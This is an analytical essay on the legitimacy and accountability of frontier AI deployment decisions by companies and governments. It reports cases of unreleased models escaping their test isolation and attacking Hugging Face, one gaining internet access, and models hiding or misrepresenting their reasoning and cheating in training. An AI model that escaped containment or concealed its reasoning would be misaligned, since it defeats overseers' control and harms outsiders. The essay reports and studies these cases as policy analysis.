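Users could complain about GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released it. A developer's mission and legal form are supposed to influence the decision before release, by making the people in charge consider more than profit. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic's charter states a similar purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Both missions appeal to public benefit, but neither commits the company to asking the public before a release.

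### What the legal forms require

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's main operating company. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit, shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Delaware's General Corporation Law doesn't set how much weight each one gets. It protects the directors' decision if they were informed, had no personal stake in it and chose something that a person of sound judgement could approve.

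Suppose a board could earn $1 billion by releasing a model now, or could spend six months on further tests. The law protects the directors well against shareholders if they choose the tests, but it would rarely force them to. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance profit against public benefit, and they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Directors owe the public no duty merely because it has an interest in the company's stated benefit. A patient whose hospital suffered an AI-assisted attack might have a claim for negligence, but couldn't sue the developer for neglecting its mission.

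OpenAI accepted further conditions when it restructured in October 2025. A non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors, who may consider only the mission, not profit, in decisions about safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. OpenAI made these commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, elected officials who supervise charities on the public's behalf. Voters therefore have an indirect means of enforcement, although an attorney general can only hold OpenAI to its commitments, not choose which models it releases.

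*The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a different safeguard at Anthropic, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who would eventually elect a majority of its board. The trustees choose their own successors. The company and certain large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the arrangement, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change it without the trustees' agreement. This is a trust in something like Locke's sense, because the trustees hold power for a purpose, but the public didn't give them that power and can't take it back. The trustees may well make a reckless release less likely, though Pettit would point out that everyone else still depends on their goodwill.

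### Mythos, from April to June

Anthropic defended the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 by its expected benefit to defenders, which outsiders had to take largely on trust. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it explained that Fable 5's safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. The same day, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a brief check of Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though the tasks were too easy to establish the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR was studying whether Mythos 5 could speed up AI research, so its check didn't show whether Fable 5's safeguards would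 stop a hacker.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This makes the April decision look better in one way and worse in another. Attackers can exploit a known flaw on any machine whose owner hasn't repaired it, so a large gain in exploitation was a good reason not to sell the model to everyone. But defenders mostly need to find flaws, and that was where the evidence of benefit was weaker. (A working exploit still helps them to see which repairs are most urgent.)

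Seven months is also a rough estimate of how long a head start could have lasted if rivals had kept to the trend. Anthropic opened general access about two months into that period, and from then on protection depended heavily on the safeguards.

Anthropic made both decisions. The government's directive to suspend Fable 5 came three days after the release. The chosen organisations and their customers benefited first, and Anthropic benefited too, because some of the world's largest companies began working with its model. Those organisations could accept or decline the offer, but a hospital outside the group had no offer to consider. In April, IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) criticised restricted releases for leaving control with a few companies and "an even smaller number of people within them". IHRB, which works on business and human rights, wants companies to treat people exposed to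 a technology as rights holders, and calls for independent audits and disclosure of risks before deployment.

Businesses dislike this kind of discretion when a government exercises it. After American officials became involved in deciding who could access models, investors and executives told Axios that they wanted rules instead of ad hoc decisions (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). A medical-device maker could reasonably have asked Anthropic for such rules in April.

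Customers had more influence than outsiders after the release. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos in September to address complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. People who had never used the models but thought they refused too little could not put pressure on Anthropic by canceling a subscription.

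### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026 involved unreleased models. During internal cybersecurity tests, they bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The testers had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic disclosed a similar escape within about a week, and both companies paused some evaluations, according to Fortune (2026).

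On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, rewarding success. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against their developers' intentions. Anthropic replied that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outsiders had no good way to tell whether OpenAI was more careful than Anthropic or had a worse problem.

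Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release it widely but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. It argued that defenders should have such tools because they have a temporary advantage, a "defender's window", before attackers catch up. Anthropic had made much the same argument for Mythos. The agreement between rivals is some evidence that the approach is sensible, but each company still decided whom to trust with these abilities.

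OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. During this pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star", so it wasn't yet claiming to meet the standard.

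In October, OpenAI cut off internet access for frontier models in training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the decision to a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a system that can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also introduces reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.

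The review before internal use is an important change, because Hugging Face suffered an attack well before any release decision. OpenAI stopped its most valuable training for eleven days, which is better evidence of caution than a mission statement because it delays products. But OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when to resume.

### Staff who doubt that release is safe

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. One difficulty is that reinforcement learning can reward a model for cheating. Another is that researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning,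 but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it. Several employees also said that executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were.

These accounts deserve considerable weight. The employees know far more than outsiders, and those who own shares have a financial reason to play down the danger. But Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Two dozen sources can establish that serious doubts exist, but not how common they are among the companies' thousands of employees.

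Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, publicly accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Fortune (2026) reported that month that, according to another researcher, the more senior employees were, the more they worried. He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. A company that accepts the argument that a rival would go ahead anyway might continue even if most of its senior staff had doubts.

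OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic is right that internal models carry risks, as the Hugging Face attack had already shown. That makes it harder to defend keeping the strongest models inside the companies, as some insiders favour. In August Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it used heavily for coding and generating data and had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but still exposes outsiders to an escape and gives the company a tool that nobody else has. The public would benefit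 only from what the company chose to share, such as a mathematical proof or a new medicine. A developer that based its authority on public benefit would therefore have a weaker case than if it had released the model safely.

### METR inside Anthropic

Outside inspectors can give the public better grounds for trust than a company's own assurances, particularly if they sometimes disagree with the company. METR had disagreed with Anthropic before it gained much access to the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report which concluded that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the report's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

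The terms of METR's work for Anthropic have varied. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, and METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of another risk, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change. A reader can be fairly confident that this review was honest. But if a company can veto unfavourable reviews, the published reviews will look better than the full set of reviews conducted.

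On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It gave up its veto over their reports but kept the right to make narrow redactions. METR's staff had been working at the company since August. Over eleven weeks they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

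METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

In its August risk report, Anthropic had given the public a more reassuring impression, saying that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the company's own figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

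The public statement could therefore have been literally true and still misleading, because "less than" a figure can mean only slightly less. The size of the gap mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. METR published its findings on 5 November. Five days later, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR's work may have prompted the admission, or the company may have been about to make it anyway.

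The public can't examine most of METR's reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason if the evidence would show rivals how to speed up their research, but it is also convenient, because almost any detailed evidence of rapid progress might help a competitor.

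METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what it was unable to discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't check which one fits best, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are a reason to trust that judgement, though its need for Anthropic's permission to return is some reason for doubt. A second inspector who saw the same evidence and reached a view independently would add more than further commentary on METR's report, for the reason given in the earlier calculation about inspectors.

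### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements for staff from four outside organisations to study models during training and internal use. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the agreements' terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects others.

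| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
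| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site, with findings for the company and the public |

Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports critics' view that the programme fell well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If Apollo is approached by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, who can ask to speak to more people.

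The restriction on conversations with employees seems the most serious, because they can point out problems that an outsider wouldn't think to look for. Those who confided in Mills might not have done so with OpenAI present. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

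Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work. This makes its research weaker evidence for the public, since a consultant's main job is to help the client, though the research may be no less useful.

All four assessors work within limits that OpenAI agreed to, and the public neither chose them nor gave them power to stop a release.

### Motives and accountability

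OpenAI and Anthropic both planned share offerings in 2026 while warning about the dangers of their products. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* discusses these warnings alongside the companies' releases. A warning can be sincere and also good publicity, because investors who hear that a model is too dangerous to sell may also conclude that it is powerful. A restricted release could therefore reflect concern about the danger, a desire for publicity, or both.

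Decisions that cost a company money are stronger evidence of its motives, but a company preparing for a share offering may gain from looking careful, so even an expensive pause doesn't prove that safety was the motive. One cautious decision also doesn't guarantee that the next will be cautious. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) points out that OpenAI treated advertising as incompatible with trustworthy AI for two years, then announced personalised advertisements in January 2026. OpenAI's mission and legal form did not prevent the change.

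The attack on Hugging Face disproves the idea that unreleased models can't harm outsiders, and the August risk report shows that a company's public summary can leave out something important. Neither case shows how common such problems are. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic disclosed it, and developers that disclose less may have worse records that the public hasn't seen.

The cases are better evidence about accountability, because they show who could make a company change its decisions. Customers got fewer refusals, and the American government had Fable 5 switched off. Employees could warn the press, and METR could contradict a risk report. People who might be harmed by an attack had comparable influence only through their governments.

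OpenAI has asked governments to establish "democratic governance for frontier AI". That request is hard to reconcile with any claim that the company's mission already entitles it to decide for everyone. OpenAI could still claim temporary permission to decide until adequate laws exist, but that claim would be much weaker for a company that lobbied against them.

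## Case records of governments as deployers and regulators

Unlike any developer, an elected government can claim that the people it governs chose it and can remove it. It also has long-established powers to tax, pay benefits and wage war. If Stone and Mittelstadt are right that such powers need no new licence, a government that deploys AI within them seems to have the authority that a developer lacks. But voters choose a government to act within the law, and two benefits scandals show how far an elected government's software can depart from the law.

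### Two benefits scandals

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a self-learning program to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch national, which the country's data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but weren't shown why they had scored highly. Families under suspicion could lose a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. By an early estimate, the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019, though not all because of the program.

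Some parents who asked for their files were left without an explanation because they received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. Parents who went to court usually lost, because the highest administrative court accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the benefits law until October 2019. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee of inquiry blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials.

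Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used only simple arithmetic. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. Someone who was unemployed for 13 fortnights and earned A$2,000 in each of the other 13 would average A$1,000 a fortnight, and so would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The government then expected people to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier.

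Robodebt had no legal basis, because the law required officials to use what people had actually earned each fortnight. Government lawyers had warned of the problem in 2014. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled against debts based on averaged income, but those rulings were unpublished, and the department neither challenged them nor changed the scheme. The government conceded a court case in November 2019 and later refunded hundreds of millions of dollars. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

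The Australian tribunal sided with people affected by Robodebt but couldn't stop the scheme, and the Dutch courts didn't use their power to stop the one affecting parents. Abiri argues that when automation weakens reason-giving, participation and review, it threatens a government's right to govern through law as well as the accuracy of its decisions. Robodebt fits this argument well, but the Dutch case fits less well because people wrote the harsh repayment rule, judges upheld it, and even a perfectly transparent program would have left it in place.

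The effect on public trust is hard to measure. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but two months later the prime minister's party again won the most seats. Trust in the Dutch parliament fell sharply over the next two years, though the pandemic and a record-long struggle to form a government probably contributed. In Australia, the governing coalition won re-election in May 2019 while Robodebt was still running. The people who suffered most told the royal commission how frightened they had become of dealing with the state, but their fear would barely affect a national average.

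These elections also show that a vote does little to protect a small group. The 26,000 parents were only 0.2 per cent of the about 13 million people who could vote in the Netherlands, so they needed a court that would hear them one at a time.

### The school in Minab

Maven Smart System is Palantir software that combines military intelligence and helps officers choose targets. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven in the 2026 war to identify top-priority targets and help select weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, although many teams were working at once.

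On that first day, 28 February, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. Many bereaved parents said they had heard half an hour or less before the strike that the school was closing. According to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), the head of the American command in the region conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

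Nobody has publicly established what part AI played in the Minab strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. It also quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes a person made the final decision, which is consistent with the Bloomberg report.

The fullest account of what went wrong comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review, who spoke to Bloomberg. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, an openly partisan newsletter, summarises their allegations:

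- American databases still listed the site as military, although satellite images showed a playground by 2018. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that had no connection to the main database.
- The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent. The regional command's team had gone from ten people to one, and none of these specialists reviewed the site.
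- Maven reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes, and some staff expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. It didn't.

The newsletter's headline goes further than this account supports, since two of the three failures would have been dangerous even without AI. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI copying current practice can speed up the same error.

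Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right about what staff expected, each side thought the other was responsible for checking. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new emphasis on civilian protection as it prepares for a divided Washington.

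Anthropic's part is even less clear. The military reportedly used its Claude model in the attack on Iran even though President Trump had told agencies to stop doing business with the company, according to *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026). *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, published by RT, a Russian state outlet with an obvious interest in the story, attributes the claim in its title to Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A developer that doesn't know how a customer uses its model can't say much about whether that use benefits anyone.

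### Answering to people without a vote

The families in Minab had no vote in the country that bombed them, an extreme case of the boundary problem. The main protection for people in their position is the law of war, which requires armed forces to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Amnesty International thinks American forces failed to do so. A United Nations fact-finding mission went further in September and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States "committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack". The experts also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

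The American government has not explained the strike on the school in Iran. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school site. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but by late November the Pentagon had not released them. The need to protect secrets about weapons and sources may justify withholding some of the findings, but it doesn't explain why the public has seen none of them after nine months.

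American voters had some power over the people responsible. O'Connor writes that Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged the war had probably contributed to their party's losses in November. But many of those voters may have been thinking about the cost of the war or the fact that it hadn't ended, and voting against a party doesn't compensate anyone in Iran.

### Who could block a release

Three proposals before Congress would give the Commerce Department new power over AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

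| Proposal | Power to block | Main evidence | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend a dangerous model's development or deployment | Developers' risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports | The release goes ahead |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse approval before release | Government evaluation | The release waits |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency power to stop a dangerous model | Government evaluators inside companies, outside checks and incident reports | The release goes ahead |

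The last column could matter most. Suppose companies finish ten frontier models in a year and the government has enough staff to assess six. Under the MONITOR Act, the other four would wait or the evaluators would rush. Under the other two, four models could reach the public before any official had examined them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly said of an earlier proposal that a release gate constrains companies only to the extent that the testing agency has the capacity to enforce it. It added that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new industry of private assessors.

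The proposals also require different amounts of proof. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), officials could use the SAFE AI Act's emergency power when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger". This power would suit a model that had begun attacking hospitals, but it would be hard to use against one that slowly made hospitals dependent on a single supplier, or one whose files anyone could download before the danger became obvious. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. But the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give a hospital's patients a claim they might otherwise struggle to bring.

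The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so an official who wanted to suspend a model would have more discretion and less guidance. The July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which welcomed the bill. All three proposals now leave stronger state laws in force, so a developer would need to satisfy more than one elected government.

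A regulator has options besides approving or rejecting a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that if tests don't show the model to be acceptably safe, the regulator could order more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

An official who can block a model can also abuse that power. The administration that ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June had already told its agencies to stop buying from the company. Even if the order was justified, a developer in that position could reasonably suspect a grudge. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process. Judging by Robodebt, that would have to include published reasons and appeal rulings that officials can't quietly ignore.

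### Pacing and the charge of capture

Some of the pressure for regulation comes from inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories, who speak for neither the public nor their employers, left governments to decide whether to slow down.

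Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He opposes a general pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. With a 90-day wait, a company could take about four such steps a year, however fast its models worked.

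David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The worry is serious because established companies can often bear costs that would ruin a newcomer. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 20 per cent for one with $100 million.

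How far Sacks's charge of capture applies depends on the details of the rules. The FRONTIER Act's requirements vary with a developer's size, and one of its sponsors says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it covers only a handful of companies. A waiting period would probably hurt the leading company more than its followers, who could use the time to catch up. Amodei's plan would look much more like capture if the leading companies wrote the tests, or if a rival needed their approval to enter the market. A rule that helps Anthropic may still protect hospital patients, so Sacks's charge is a reason to examine the plan closely but not enough to reject it.

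### What the midterms authorised

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January. Before the vote, Johnson (2026) argued in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters didn't trust AI company leaders to make decisions in society's interest. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly.

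Even if Transformer is right, the new Congress has full authority to legislate on AI. Someone who voted Democratic because of the Iran war still elected a representative who can vote on the MONITOR Act. But if few people voted on AI, it is hard to say that the public chose a particular policy. Neither a senator who wants to pause AI nor a developer who wants to release a model can honestly cite the result as public approval. The ballot measures came closer to direct decisions, but only for the places that held them. New federal legislation would also need the signature of Trump, whom voters elected two years earlier, or enough votes to override his veto.

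### A public or allied developer

If a company lacks the authority to deploy a powerful system, a government could build one. Belfield favours a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. He thinks such a project could be more legitimate, safer, more peaceful and less prone to misuse than one run by a large technology company or a single state. Several governments would have to agree on what to build, and voters could remove those governments. Training at a few heavily guarded sites would make theft harder, and combining rival projects would remove one reason to rush. Belfield also expects frontier training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states, which may leave only a few very powerful organisations to choose between.

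Combining the projects would also remove competitors who might expose a mistake, and customers would have no other supplier. Governments that owned the only frontier system would find it awkward to suspend it. Belfield's proposed international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, could help if its inspectors didn't depend on the project's members. He would back it with an agreement to deny advanced chips to countries without a certified system of regulation. That would give countries a strong incentive to regulate, but those outside the alliance might see it as another decision richer states had made for them.

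Minab shows a further danger of a public project. It would give governments, which have armies and police forces, direct control of systems that they now have to buy from companies, which can sometimes refuse. Voters in the member countries could vote out a government that misused the technology, but only if they found out. If those countries had a billion citizens between them, about seven in eight of the world's people would still have no vote, and some of them would have good reason to fear becoming targets.
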